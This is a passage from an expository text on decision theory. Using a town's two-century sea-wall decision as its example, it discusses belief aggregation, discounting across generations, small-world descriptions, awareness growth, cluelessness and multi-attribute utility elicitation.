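One way to repair the principle is to apply it to outcomes but not to gambles. The town must then respect its residents' agreement about what would be good, but it judges for itself what is likely. Broome, who once argued for this approach, explains its appeal by saying that democratic principles may require a government to act on people's wants, but that requiring it to act on their beliefs is a different matter. In the case of the wall, Ana and Ben disagree about every outcome, since she does well when he does badly. The principle therefore doesn't settle whether to build, and the town can reject the wall without overruling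 anyone's judgement of an outcome. This approach also lets the town value equality, because its utility no longer has to be a weighted sum.

The repair works only if people's preferences about outcomes don't depend on their beliefs, but in Jeffrey's theory they always do. If the council had treated "the wall is built" as an outcome, Ana and Ben would both have called it good, and the repaired principle would have implied that the town should build it. Their disagreement appeared only when the table split that outcome according to how fast the sea rises. But "the wall is built and the sea rises fast" could also happen in many ways, and two residents who both like it might be expecting different ones.

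Because Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions are atomless, this division never ends, so Broome thinks this escape is unavailable within their theory. He does not think the objection is conclusive for every theory, since a complete possible world leaves nothing uncertain and might serve as an outcome in another one. But a resident judging complete worlds would have to consider two centuries of detail at once, and nobody has preferences about many objects of that size.

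Broome therefore asked whether Harsanyi's theorem itself holds in Jeffrey's theory. Part of the way, it does. Let U be zero for the proposition that is true whatever happens. As long as some proposition matters to each person while leaving everyone else indifferent, the town's preferences satisfy

P(A)U(A) = e₁P₁(A)U₁(A) + … + eₙPₙ(A)Uₙ(A)

for every proposition A, with positive weights e₁, …, eₙ. It is the *products* of probability and utility that add up. If everyone assigns A the same probability, we can divide it out, and the town's utility is a weighted sum of the residents'. If their probabilities differ, we can't.

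Broome needs two strong assumptions to prove that the probabilities must agree. The first is that for every level of value on one person's scale, some proposition has that value for her while everyone else is indifferent to it. Broome finds this implausible. Nuclear war is close to the worst thing that could happen on most people's scales, and the assumption requires something just as bad for one person that nobody else minds. The second is that everyone's utility is unlimited in both directions, which fixes the probabilities that Jeffrey's theory otherwise does not fully determine. He says it would be a large coincidence if this were true of everybody.

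His counterexamples show that neither assumption is enough alone. In one, some preferences for society satisfy the axioms and the Pareto principle, but none of them makes society's utility a sum of individual utilities.

Broome had expected the proof to be easier in Jeffrey's theory, since it offers more utility functions to choose from. The difficulty made him suspect the other versions of the theorem. Those versions fix probabilities and utilities tightly by using gambles that could never happen. So the town's utility may have to be a weighted sum only because the theorem requires the town to follow its residents' opinions about impossible gambles.

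He trusts the theorem more when it is about what is good for people than when it is about what they prefer. In his view, how good a gamble is for Ana depends on a single set of probabilities that applies to everyone, not on her own guess about the sea. With shared probabilities, the theorem needs only the weak assumption behind the formula above. Someone still has to supply those probabilities, and for sea levels in 2226, they are much of what people disagree about.

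### Relying on the probabilities people share

Gilboa and colleagues restrict the Pareto principle for gambles to what they call lotteries, options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If all residents are indifferent between two lotteries, the town must be too. A raffle for beach huts is a lottery in this sense, but the wall is not, because Ana and Ben disagree about how likely each result is.

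This condition is weak enough to avoid the impossibility. Gilboa and colleagues prove that it holds if and only if the town's utility function is a linear combination of the residents' utility functions and its probability function is a linear combination of their probability functions. The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, which concerns lotteries whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The result for probabilities needs a further argument. Suppose every resident gives some event a probability of one half, while the town gives it more. If the town prefers a marsh to a car park, it will prefer "marsh if the event happens, car park if not" to the reverse, although every resident is indifferent between the two. The condition forbids this, so the town must also assign one half. Gilboa and colleagues use such cases to show that, in general, the town's probabilities must depend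 linearly on the residents'.

If the town gives Ana and Ben equal weight on both counts, it assigns a 50% probability to a fast rise, values the wall at −10 and does not build it. The theorem does not determine the weights. Without further conditions, it even allows the town to copy one resident completely or to give someone's interests a negative weight.

Mongin raises a difficulty about unanimous probabilities that also affects this repair. Suppose an urn holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones. Ana and Ben each draw a ball in private and put it back, then report the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who drew white reports 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew black reports 90%. If both residents report 10%, an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white, so the total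 is certainly even. Yet the restricted principle requires the town to agree with them that it is probably odd.

The residents disagree with the observer because they have not shared their evidence. If they hear each other's answers, both will realise that two white balls have come up, and they will agree with the observer. This suggests that the residents of a real town should discuss the sea before anyone averages their opinions of it. It also shows that agreement about probabilities, like agreement about plans, can be misleading when people have different reasons for it.

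Averaging also causes a problem when new evidence arrives, as it will over two centuries. Suppose a tide gauge gives a reading that has an 80% chance of appearing if the rise will be fast and a 40% chance if it will be slow. The usual rule for revising probabilities moves Ana from 90% to 94.7% and Ben from 10% to 18.2%, which average 56.5%. But if the town applies the same rule to its own 50%, it gets 66.7%. The two calculations agree only if the town changes the weights it gives to the residents' beliefs. Ana had given this reading a 76% chance and Ben only 44%, so her weight must rise from 50% to about 63%. To update the weights this way, the town must keep a record of each resident's forecasts.

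Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017) trace the conflict to the Pareto principle and statewise dominance, the rule that a plan is better if its result is better in every state. As a compromise, they weaken both, so that the town must prefer a plan only if it does better by both standards. The resulting rule mixes the residents' own expected utilities with an expected utility for society. For the wall, the residents' expectations add up to 14, and society's is −10 if society's utility is the total of the residents' utilities. If the residents' expectations have a share α of the mixture, the wall scores 14α − 10(1 − α), so the town builds it when α is above about 42%. Respecting the residents' bet then means choosing a plan that is worse by the town's own measure however fast the sea rises, which is a serious drawback.

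### Residents who discount differently

People who agree about every probability can still disagree about how much a delay matters. The procrastinator in Pitis's 2023 paper can be treated as a group of two such people. One values play at 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and the other values work at 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Every morning, one more day of play followed by a life of work has a higher combined value (3.20) than starting work at once (3.00), so the procrastinator never starts.

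Adding the two values looked reasonable, and by Harsanyi's theorem a group with agreed probabilities has no alternative to some weighted sum. Pitis proves that the trouble is general. The proof uses four conditions:

- The group's ranking and each member's ranking satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- They are also dynamically consistent, so today's ranking of plans for tomorrow matches tomorrow's.
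- If every member is indifferent between two plans, so is the group. (Pitis leaves out the rest of the Pareto principle so that a group can oppose a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent.)
- The method works whatever the members' preferences are, and each member's preferences make some difference to the result.

No ranking for the group satisfies all of these, as the following example shows. Ana has a discount factor of 0.9, Ben has one of 0.5, and the town's utility is a times Ana's plus b times Ben's. The town is about to take some step, such as building the wall, and is comparing plans for afterwards. Dynamic consistency again gives the town's utility a recursive form, so the difference in utility between any two plans now must be Γ times their difference after the step, with the same Γ for every pair.

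| How two plans differ after the step | Difference for the town then | Difference for the town now | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 better for Ana, equal for Ben | 10a | 9a | 0.9 |
| Equal for Ana, 10 better for Ben | 10b | 5b | 0.5 |

Γ cannot be both 0.9 and 0.5. The conflict disappears if a or b is zero, but then one resident counts for nothing.

The argument needs pairs of plans between which only one resident has a preference. Pitis constructs them by choosing randomly between plans. If Ben prefers plan X to plan Y and plan Y to plan Z, some random choice between X and Z will be exactly as good for him as Y, but Ana will usually still prefer one to the other.

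The town can still have a utility function today. If it adds up Ana's and Ben's discounted values for each complete history and ranks lotteries over histories by the expected total, its ranking satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and the Pareto principle. The contradiction arises only when the town uses the same weights again after the step, regardless of what has happened, and also requires its new ranking to match the old one. The Pareto condition, dynamic consistency and weights that ignore the past therefore conflict in a group whose members discount differently and all have positive weight.

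Economists had found related results for streams of consumption. Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that a social ranking can respect the Pareto principle, ignore history and stay consistent over time only if each person's utility is additive over time and society's utility is a linear combination of theirs. If the ranking must also be stationary, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber considers these conditions unlikely to hold for real people. In 2015 Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv concluded that a group whose members have different discount rates must be inconsistent over time unless one member dictates its choices.

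Millner and Heal, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that this conclusion conflates consistency over time, time invariance and Koopmans's stationarity, under which delaying two streams equally leaves their ranking unchanged. Time invariance means that a ranking depends on how far off things are, not on the calendar date, so the residents of 2126 evaluate their next century as today's residents evaluate theirs. Stationarity and time invariance together imply consistency. If a group's members discount differently and none of them dictates the ranking, the group cannot be stationary, but it can still be consistent if it gives up time invariance.

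The procrastinator's preferences are time invariant because the person applies the same table to the days ahead every morning, and so abandons the previous day's plan. Someone who kept using the first morning's table would play once and then work. Millner and Heal add that we cannot learn from people's choices which of the two properties a group should keep, but they argue that time-invariant social preferences are often a poor choice.

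### A town that remembers

Pitis's repair works in the same way. The group may change its weights as time passes, provided that it changes them by a fixed rule:

new weight = old weight × the member's discount factor ÷ Γ.

With Γ set at 1, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.5 after the first day, and the weight on work falls from 1 to 0.9. On the second morning, always working is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68. The person therefore starts work as planned. Pitis proves that this rule satisfies all four conditions if the group's ranking can depend on what has already happened.

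Such a group can keep track of the weights by storing one extra number for each member instead of its whole past, which would soon become unmanageable. The choice of Γ remains open because dividing everybody's weight by the same amount does not change the ranking of plans from that point on. The choice matters only for comparing futures that follow different pasts, and Pitis calls this a moral question that the theorem does not settle.

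The rule gives the most patient residents more and more weight over time. If Ana's yearly factor is 0.99, Ben's is 0.97 and they start with equal weights, Ana's weight is almost 8 times Ben's after a century and 59 times Ben's after two. The town therefore discounts less and less steeply. If both would get the same benefit in each year, its yearly factor rises from 0.98 at the start to almost 0.99 after two centuries. This isn't unfair to Ben by his own standards, since he agreed from the beginning that those later years mattered very little to him.

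But the residents of 2226 may not want what Ana and Ben wanted. A perfectly consistent town would still follow the plan its founders ranked highest, whatever later generations think of it. Pitis calls this a dictatorship of the first period. Giving each future generation a positive weight does not solve the problem if there are infinitely many of them and their utilities are bounded. The weights must then shrink so fast that some finite number of early generations decides almost everything.

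At the other extreme, one could choose the fixed way of acting that does best on average by everyone's standards. For the procrastinator, this means always working, which gives a value of 3.00. But playing once at the start would raise the first day's value to 3.20 without lowering the value of any later day.

Pitis proposes a compromise called *historical discounting*, which gradually reduces the influence of the founders' preferences. At each step, the new weight is η times the weight given by the memory rule, plus (1 − η) times a fresh weight that reflects current preferences. If η is 1, the founders' preferences always govern the group, while if η is 0, the group resets its weights every day and procrastinates. For η = 0.9, with Γ at 1 and fresh weights of 1, play has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55 on the second day and work has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91.

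To test this, Pitis supposes that the person's tastes change over the first ten days, from wanting to play now to wanting to play once every ten days. The table shows the best plan for several values of η and how much each plan is worth judged by the person's tastes on the first day.

| η | Best plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then one day in ten | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 days, then one day in ten | 2.932 |
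| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play one day in ten | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play one day in ten | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then work for ever | 3.200 |

When η is 0.98, the person eventually lives by the new tastes, and the first-day loss is only 0.002. This compromise gives up a little dynamic consistency so that later preferences count.

The loss is small in this example because the distant future has almost no weight on the first day. With a daily factor of 0.9, an event 50 days away has about half a percent of the weight it would have without discounting. If a town's founders discount by only 1% a year, an event 50 years away still has about 60% of its undiscounted weight. If later residents let the sea wall fall into ruin, these founders lose a great deal by their own standards. Founders who care most about the long term therefore have the most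 to lose from sharing control with later generations.

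## Describing a distant future

A council has to describe the possible futures of its town over two centuries before it can rank them. The examples so far have used phrases such as "a small rise" and "the town thrives", which leave out nearly everything that would happen. Most of the obstacles this creates are practical, and concern what people can imagine, put into words or assign a probability to more than whether their preferences are consistent.

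### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage called a decision a grand world if its states and consequences leave out nothing relevant. Kim (2012) reports in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge* that Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to carry his principle to that level of detail, since people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He meant people to apply it to simplified small worlds.

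*Making decisions in large worlds* uses two proverbs from Savage to distinguish a small world, where people can always look before they leap, from a large world, where there are some bridges they cannot cross until they come to them. A sea wall that will stand for two centuries belongs to a large world, because today's council cannot work out what the council of 2150 should do about every event that might have happened by then.

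Kim thinks the difficulty is more basic than a shortage of time or memory. Nobody can have a preference between two complete histories of the world, because each is too complex to grasp, just as nobody can say which of two sounds is more pleasant if both are too high to hear. The demand that preferences be coherent cannot apply where there are none, which is a problem for the idea of giving every history its own utility. When the council scored twenty decades as good or bad, it was ranking histories in a small world that left out almost everything about each decade.

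### When a simplification reverses the choice

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce held that a simplification is good only if refining it would not reverse the choice. He wanted a theory that ordinary people could use. According to *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), he argued that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory was inadequate because it does not apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life.

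The sea wall can easily fail Joyce's condition. Suppose decline has a utility of 0, and the town has an 80% chance of thriving if the council builds the wall and a 60% chance if it doesn't. If "the town thrives" has a single positive utility, building is better, whatever that utility is. But the town can thrive with its marsh, at a utility of 90, or without it, at a utility of 50, and the wall makes losing the marsh much more likely.

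| | Thrives with its marsh | Thrives without it | Average utility if it thrives | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | 8% | 72% | 54 | 43.2 |
| Do not build | 54% | 6% | 86 | 51.6 |

When the description includes the marsh, the council should not build the wall. "The town thrives" has no single utility here, because the town tends to thrive in better ways without the wall. Savage's theory requires a consequence to have the same value whichever act produces it, so "the town thrives" cannot be a consequence.

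Jeffrey's theory can use a less detailed description of the future. The proposition "the council builds and the town thrives" has a utility of 54, and "the council does not build and the town thrives" has a utility of 86. Multiplying these by 80% and 60% gives 43.2 and 51.6, the same results as the more detailed calculation. A proposition's utility depends on how the town is likely to thrive, just as it did when an ecologist's news raised the utility of "the town thrives" from 66 to 82.

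Bradley calls a theory "representation tolerant" if people can apply it to whichever description of their problem they find useful. He thinks this matters because the council may overlook something important if its description leaves out too much, but will run out of time if it includes too much. A feature is worth including if the choice is sensitive to it and the council can judge it. For the distant future, these requirements often conflict. The number of people living on low ground in 2200 might matter more than anything else in the calculation, but hardly anyone could estimate it.

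Even in Jeffrey's theory, a coarse description gives the right answer only if the council's coarse judgements match the finer ones it would make. A councillor who has never thought about the marsh may give both kinds of thriving a utility of 70 and support the wall.

### Whether any description is stable

Kim doubts that any description people can grasp is detailed enough. He imagines Carl, who can spend a small inheritance on snorkelling in the Maldives or invest it for a good chance of affording a trip to Mount Everest. At first Carl considers only whether the investment will succeed, and prefers to invest. Then he has two further thoughts, either of which could change his choice. He expects the stock market to do badly, which makes him less confident in the investment. He also realises that bad weather could keep him from the summit, and that going and failing might be worse than not going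 at all.

Kim distinguishes two standards for a sufficiently detailed description. A description has weak refinement stability if no further detail would change the person's preferences, and strong refinement stability if no further detail would change their probabilities or utilities either. He argues that every description simple enough to understand fails the strong standard, because some neglected event will always be correlated with the events already considered, and new details can introduce new values or change how a person trades off the old ones. If so, a person who wants to take everything relevant into account will never find a small world.

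This argument is persuasive about the strong standard, but a decision requires much less. In the original sea-wall table, building is better as long as the probability of a large rise is above one third. If a new study lowers the council's estimate from 40% to 37%, the description fails the strong standard, but the council still builds. Further detail matters to the decision only if it could change which option is best. The council can't prove that no such detail exists, but it can look for the most likely ones, and the marsh is an obvious candidate.

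Kim proposes that people construct their beliefs and desires afresh for each decision, relative to a goal they adopt for it. Councils often work this way. But a council that aims to protect houses in one decade and restore habitats in the next could end up with inconsistent rankings, and someone who cares about what happens over two centuries needs consistent ones.

### The comparison with a game of chance

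If every description leaves something out, it is unclear how much authority a calculation based on one has. Shafer (1986) concludes in *Savage Revisited* that an expected utility analysis is only an argument by analogy, which compares the decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The comparison may or may not be convincing, and sometimes a different kind of argument is better. He also thinks Savage's case for his postulates relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. In Shafer's view, people construct their probabilities, preferences and the small worlds they use.

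For the sea wall, the analogy with a die works fairly well for storm surges over the next ten years, because there are long records of past surges, but it does not work at all for the region's politics in 2150. A council might reasonably give more weight to another argument, such as that it should not destroy a marsh nobody knows how to rebuild.

Defenders of expected utility can accept this and still reply that the representation theorems apply no matter how the council formed its preferences. The argument about the marsh must also lead to a ranking, and if that ranking contains a cycle, the council has a reason to think again. This reply successfully defends the claim that a utility function can fit the council's preferences. But Shafer's conclusion is about using the theory to form preferences the council does not yet have, and he seems right about that.

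Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) think it is often ridiculous to assume that a complex problem comes with a natural set of states. *Constructive Decision Theory* starts instead with people ranking instructions written in their own language, such as "if the tide gauge passes the red mark, build the wall; otherwise restore the dunes". If the ranking satisfies certain axioms, there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that represent it as expected utility. People may leave some pairs of instructions unranked, and they may treat two descriptions of one event as different events. A councillor could therefore respond differently to "a hundred-year flood" and "a flood with a 1% chance each year".

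This freedom makes the result less informative. Blume and colleagues cite a finding by Grabiszewski that, in a finite problem, preferences that are complete, transitive and satisfy a monotonicity condition always fit expected utility under *some* choice of states and outcomes. As with redescribing outcomes, the theory rules out little unless acceptable descriptions are limited. The derived states may also have little to do with the coast, because they reflect how the council thinks about the sea, and the council may have left out the cause of a future flood.

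### Concepts that go out of date

A council might hope to avoid these problems by defining its utilities on complete physical descriptions of the world, which leave nothing out. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against this approach, which he calls reductive utility. It has three parts:

- Each possible world is a complete physical arrangement of the universe.
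- A rational agent's preferences correspond to a utility function on these worlds.
- A computer could calculate that function, to any desired accuracy, from a description of the world.

People mostly care about things like heritage rather than particles. If worlds are described as arrangements of particles, the utility function has to include a method for finding heritage in them. The list of particles also depends on current physics. A reviewer of Demski's post explains that the agent would have to redefine its utility function whenever its understanding of physics improved, a problem called an ontological crisis.

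Over two centuries, people can discover that something they valued doesn't exist. In 1826, a town council might have wanted its marsh to give off less miasma, the bad air that many doctors then blamed for fevers. Miasma turned out not to exist, so a utility function defined on amounts of it would have nothing to apply to today. But if the council had valued "the residents are free of fever", it could have kept that value and changed only its beliefs about drains and mosquitoes.

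Demski prefers Jeffrey and Bolker's framework because it allows the second approach. It gives chairs and quarks equal standing and does not require complete worlds, so the council can judge "the town keeps its harbour" without first evaluating every physical arrangement in which that is true.

The reviewer agrees that changing concepts are a real problem but thinks the framework offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their utilities. The reviewer also thinks one can solve the problem without giving up utility functions, and points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps them but replaces ordinary expected values. The criticism of Jeffrey and Bolker seems fair. Everyday concepts change as well as scientific ones, and a council that values "a fishing fleet" would need a way to decide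 whether a row of unmanned boats counts as one.

Demski's other objection is that requiring utilities to be computable rules out caring about whether someone *ever* presses a button. He thinks the agent only needs to be able to calculate expected utilities, which it can sometimes do in that case. The reviewer doubts that this is often possible, asks whether anyone needs uncomputable utilities, and would rather understand the computable ones first.

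Demski later explained that he had set up a false dichotomy to combine several points. One can define utilities on propositions without wanting any of them to be uncomputable. The problem with the button does not arise for the sea wall, because a daily record of two centuries has about 73,000 entries and a program could read them all. Changes in what people mean by a healthy marsh or a thriving town are a much greater obstacle.

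### Possibilities nobody thought of

A description can also leave out a possibility. The sea-wall table has two states, a small rise and a large one. Suppose the council then learns that an ice sheet could collapse and raise the sea far above any wall the council could build. In that case, the town is lost with or without a wall. The utility is 0 without a wall and −20 with one, because the town has also paid for it.

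The usual rule for revising probabilities cannot deal with this, because it covers only learning that something already considered is true or false, and the council had never considered an extreme rise. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, called *reverse Bayesianism*. Under this rule, people who discover a new possibility should lower the probabilities of the old ones while keeping the ratios between them the same.

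If the council gives the extreme rise a probability of 10%, the 60% and 40% shrink to 54% and 36%. Building then has an expected utility of 0.54 × 70 + 0.36 × 60 − 0.1 × 20 = 57.4, and not building has one of 54. If the council later rules out the extreme rise, the usual rule restores the 60% and 40%, which explains the name. The rule for adding a possibility doesn't set its probability. Above about 23%, the wall would no longer be worth building.

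Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that rationality does not always require people to keep the old ratios, because a new possibility sometimes gives them a reason to change them. An ice sheet that can collapse completely can probably also collapse in part, which would cause a large rise. The council might therefore sensibly decide that a large rise is now as likely as a small one. If it assigns 45% to each and 10% to the extreme rise, building leads by 56.5 to 45, a much wider margin than before.

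They also argue that when awareness grows, there is no clear boundary between a person's old commitments and new ones. Before the discovery, the council treated "a large rise" and "more than a small rise" as the same and gave both a probability of 40%. The two now differ because an extreme rise is also more than a small one, so the council cannot preserve both of the old ratios.

| Ratio that stays at 60 to 40 | Small | Large | Extreme | Build | Do not build |
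|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rise to large rise | 54% | 36% | 10% | 57.4 | 54 |
| Small rise to anything more | 60% | 30% | 10% | 58 | 60 |

The council should build the sea wall under the first way of keeping its old opinions, but not under the second. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that the rule applies only to the states as the council originally listed them. But then the decision would depend on whether somebody wrote "large" or "more than small" in the minutes, and that is a poor reason to build. Reverse Bayesianism is better as a default for cases where the discovery has no bearing on the older possibilities.

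The council could allow for surprises by adding a state called "something nobody has thought of". This is awkward in Savage's theory, because an act must have a definite consequence in every state, and nobody can say what building a wall would lead to in this one. In Jeffrey's theory, "we build the wall and something nobody has thought of happens" is a proposition, so it can have a utility, though the council has little to base that utility on.

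The reflection principle that London and Mohseni rely on is of little help here, because a council can check it for two wall designs it might discover but not for discoveries it cannot describe. In *Bounded Rationality and Small Worlds*, Grant and Quiggin look for conditions on beliefs and preferences under which someone whose awareness grows over time still has an adequate small world for a given decision. They treat this as equivalent to asking whether the person can follow a consistent strategy as they become aware of new possibilities. For the council, that would mean it could start the wall now without expecting later discoveries to make it regret the plan.

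The council can satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Jeffrey both before and after a discovery. Its preferences can be complete and transitive over every option it is aware of at the time, and the axioms place no conditions on how the earlier and later preferences relate.

### Many decisions without one grand world

Over two centuries, the town will make thousands of decisions, each with its own small world of states and outcomes. One way to keep the decisions consistent is to combine these small worlds into one enormous set of states and one set of outcomes. Pivato (2024) shows in *Categorical decision theory and global subjective expected utility representations* that this can be impossible. He also considers it wasteful, because it requires beliefs about combinations of events that nobody will ever observe together and comparisons between outcomes that will never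 be offered together.

One of his examples is an employee who will join one of three divisions. The first holds performance reviews from January to June, the second from May to October, and the third from September to February. She always wants her review as late as possible, so she prefers May over February in the first division, September over May in the second, and February over September in the third. Her rankings are transitive within each division and agree wherever the periods overlap, but together they form a cycle.

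Beliefs can have the same problem. In Pivato's other example, a doctor has consistent beliefs about each pair of three organ systems, but no single set of probabilities for all three fits those beliefs. Suppose the town has three beaches, and a separate study of each pair finds that each beach has an even chance of gaining sand and that the two have an 80% chance of going opposite ways. Every beach must either gain or lose sand, so at least two of the three must go the same way. At most two of the three pairs can therefore differ, which means the probabilities of differing can add up to at most 200%, but those in the studies add up to 240%.

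Pivato's framework uses category theory, a branch of algebra that describes objects through their relationships. Here the objects are the different sets of states and outcomes. The relationships include acts, analogies between problems, and links between less and more aware views of the same problem. Without requiring a single all-inclusive world, he gives axioms under which a person has probabilities for every source of uncertainty and utilities for every set of outcomes, and these agree wherever the relationships connect them.

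This is a more realistic ideal for a long-lived town than Savage's grand world. The council could use one set of beliefs about the sea for both the wall and the harbour without combining them with beliefs about every other uncertainty it will ever face. But the framework does not resolve a conflict like the one between the beach studies. If the council ever faces a decision that depends on all three beaches, it will have to revise or reject at least one of the studies.

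### Cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have almost no idea whether our actions make the world better or worse overall. An action's effects keep spreading, largely because small changes in people's lives affect who meets whom and which children are born. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Hitler. The effects anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman concludes that if the rightness of an action depends on all its effects, nobody has much idea which actions are right.

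A common reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. In the original table, building the wall leads by 6. Suppose building it will also, through some long chain of events, make the far future either better or worse by 1,000. If both are equally likely, the expected effect is 0 and building still leads by 6. Lenman is suspicious of this reasoning, because a lack of evidence does not itself make two possibilities equally likely.

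In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves defends the reply for some cases. If the council moves a meeting by a minute, this will eventually change who is born, but for every story in which the move leads to a disaster, there is an equally credible one in which keeping the original time does. This symmetry justifies treating disaster as equally likely either way. She thinks the serious problem arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. The wall might tempt thousands of people to settle on low ground, where a later flood would kill them. It might also give the town the wealth and time to move inland safely. These stories are not symmetrical, so the same argument does not justify treating them as equally likely.

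If the probability that the long-run effect is good is p, its expected value is 1,000 × (2p − 1).

| Probability that the long-run effect is good | Expected long-run effect | Total lead of building |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −100 | −94 |
| 49.7% | −6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 6 |
| 55% | 100 | 106 |

The council should build the sea wall if the probability is above 49.7%, but nobody can estimate the wall's effects on the far future to within a fraction of a percentage point.

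The council could be in either of two situations that people often confuse. In the first, it has no single probability for the good effect and considers anything from 45% to 55% reasonable. Like an imprecise estimate of the sea's rise, this can leave building and not building unranked, which violates completeness.

Alternatively, the council may have a precise probability with almost nothing to support it. Perhaps the chairman said 52% and nobody objected. The expected long-run effect is then 40, and building leads by 46. If the chairman had said 48%, building would be behind by 34. Neither probability makes the council violate any axiom, since its preferences can be complete, transitive and independent in both cases.

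Oddly, then, only the more candid council violates expected utility theory. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler criticised this in a 2009 article, and *All statistical conclusions require assumptions* (2019) reproduces its opening. They argue that without information any choice of probabilities is arbitrary, and that admitting this is more rational than pretending otherwise. They think rationality requires a compromise between coherence and justification. The council must still either build or not, and a defender of completeness could say that it may as well settle on a number. A number picked for that reason is no better supported than the chairman's, because having to choose does not give the council evidence about the far future.

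## Finding out the utilities and computing with them

Once the council has a workable description of the future and a probability for each possibility, it still has to determine the utilities and find the plan with the highest expected utility. For the original sea-wall table, with four outcomes and two plans, both tasks would take an afternoon. With more detail, the numbers of outcomes and plans grow so quickly that the council has to make simplifying assumptions about its own values, some of which may be false.

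### The standard gamble

In the sea-wall table, a wall and a large rise had a utility of 60. That number came from a method decision analysts call the standard gamble. An interviewer offers the council either the outcome for certain or a gamble with a chance p of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and changes p until the council finds the two options equally good. Suppose the council takes the gamble at 90%, refuses it at 20%, takes it at 75%, refuses it at 45%, takes it at 65%, refuses it at 55%, and is indifferent at 60%. The utility is then 60. Approaching the answer from both sides helps because people's answers tend to drift towards the first number they hear.

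People who choose as most do in Allais's ticket gamble give extra weight to certainty, which raises the p they ask for. The interviewer can check for this by making both prospects risky. The council now compares a 50% chance of a wall and a large rise with some chance of the best outcome, and each prospect otherwise gives the worst outcome. By independence, the council should be indifferent when the chance of the best outcome is 30%, half its earlier answer of 60%. If it says 25% instead, its answer implies a utility of 50 for a wall and a large rise, while its earlier answer implied 60.

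This inconsistency may not affect the decision. If the other utilities in the table are right, building is better whenever the utility of a wall and a large rise is above 45, so the council should build whether the true figure is 50 or 60. The council would then need to answer only one question, which is whether it prefers a wall and a large rise to the gamble with p at 45%. If it does, it should build.

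### Ten scales instead of ten million outcomes

Suppose the council describes the town by ten attributes, such as flood safety, the marsh and the fishing fleet, and gives each attribute one of five levels. That makes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible outcomes. After assigning a utility of 100 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, the council would need 9,765,623 standard gambles to measure the rest. At one minute per gamble, this would take more than 18 years without a break.

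Histories are far more numerous. If the town can be in good, fair or poor condition in each of 200 years, it has 3²⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 2.7 × 10⁹⁵. Physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Measuring the utility of every outcome directly has other drawbacks. According to Panchal's lecture slides for engineers, *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, the result is awkward to use in calculations, and the method makes no use of any structure in the person's preferences. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) developed methods that use this structure. They present them in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, the manuscript of what became the standard textbook.

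The simplest structure is *additive independence*, which an interviewer can test with two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | Good marsh, good library | Poor marsh, poor library |
| Toss 2 | Good marsh, poor library | Poor marsh, good library |

Both tosses give the marsh an even chance of being good, and the library too. They differ only in which marsh goes with which library. If the council is indifferent between them, and between all similar lotteries over its ten attributes, then only the chances for each attribute matter to it. Its utility function, on a scale from 0 to 1, has the form

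u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + k₁₀u₁₀,

where each uᵢ is a scale for one attribute, running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and the weights kᵢ add up to 1. Each scale has three levels between its ends, so the council needs 30 gambles for the scales. A weight is the utility of having one attribute at its best and all the others at their worst, so one gamble can measure it. Nine gambles give nine weights, and the tenth is whatever remains. The council has replaced nearly ten million questions with 39.

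The town's two escape routes break this condition. In a flood, people can leave by the coast road or by the railway, and having either is almost as good as having both. Suppose having neither is worth 0, having one is worth 0.8 and having both is worth 1. A coin toss between having both routes and having neither is worth 0.5, while a toss between having only the road and having only the railway is worth 0.8. The additive form makes these tosses equally good, whatever the weights.

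A weaker condition allows for this. One attribute is *utility independent* of another if the council's preferences between gambles on the first do not depend on the level of the second. Panchal illustrates the test with a fire service that sends two ladder trucks to each fire. Suppose the second truck takes six minutes to arrive. The interviewer asks what arrival time for the first truck would be exactly as good as an even chance of one minute or five. If the answer is the same when the second truck takes eight minutes, the first truck's time passes this test.

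If each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, the utility function needs only one extra term, k₁₂u₁u₂. For the escape routes, weights of 0.8 and 0.8 and an extra term of −0.6 give the right utility for having both routes, 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1. In the fire-service example, the extra term means that a quick second truck matters more when the first is slow.

Ralph Keeney extended this to any number of attributes in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974), which gives one assumption to check for each attribute and describes how the method was applied to Mexico City's airport, using six attributes. The weights no longer have to add up to 1, so ten attributes take 40 questions. However, a single number now determines how all the attributes interact, so they must either all be substitutes, like the road and the railway, or all be complements, which are worth more together.

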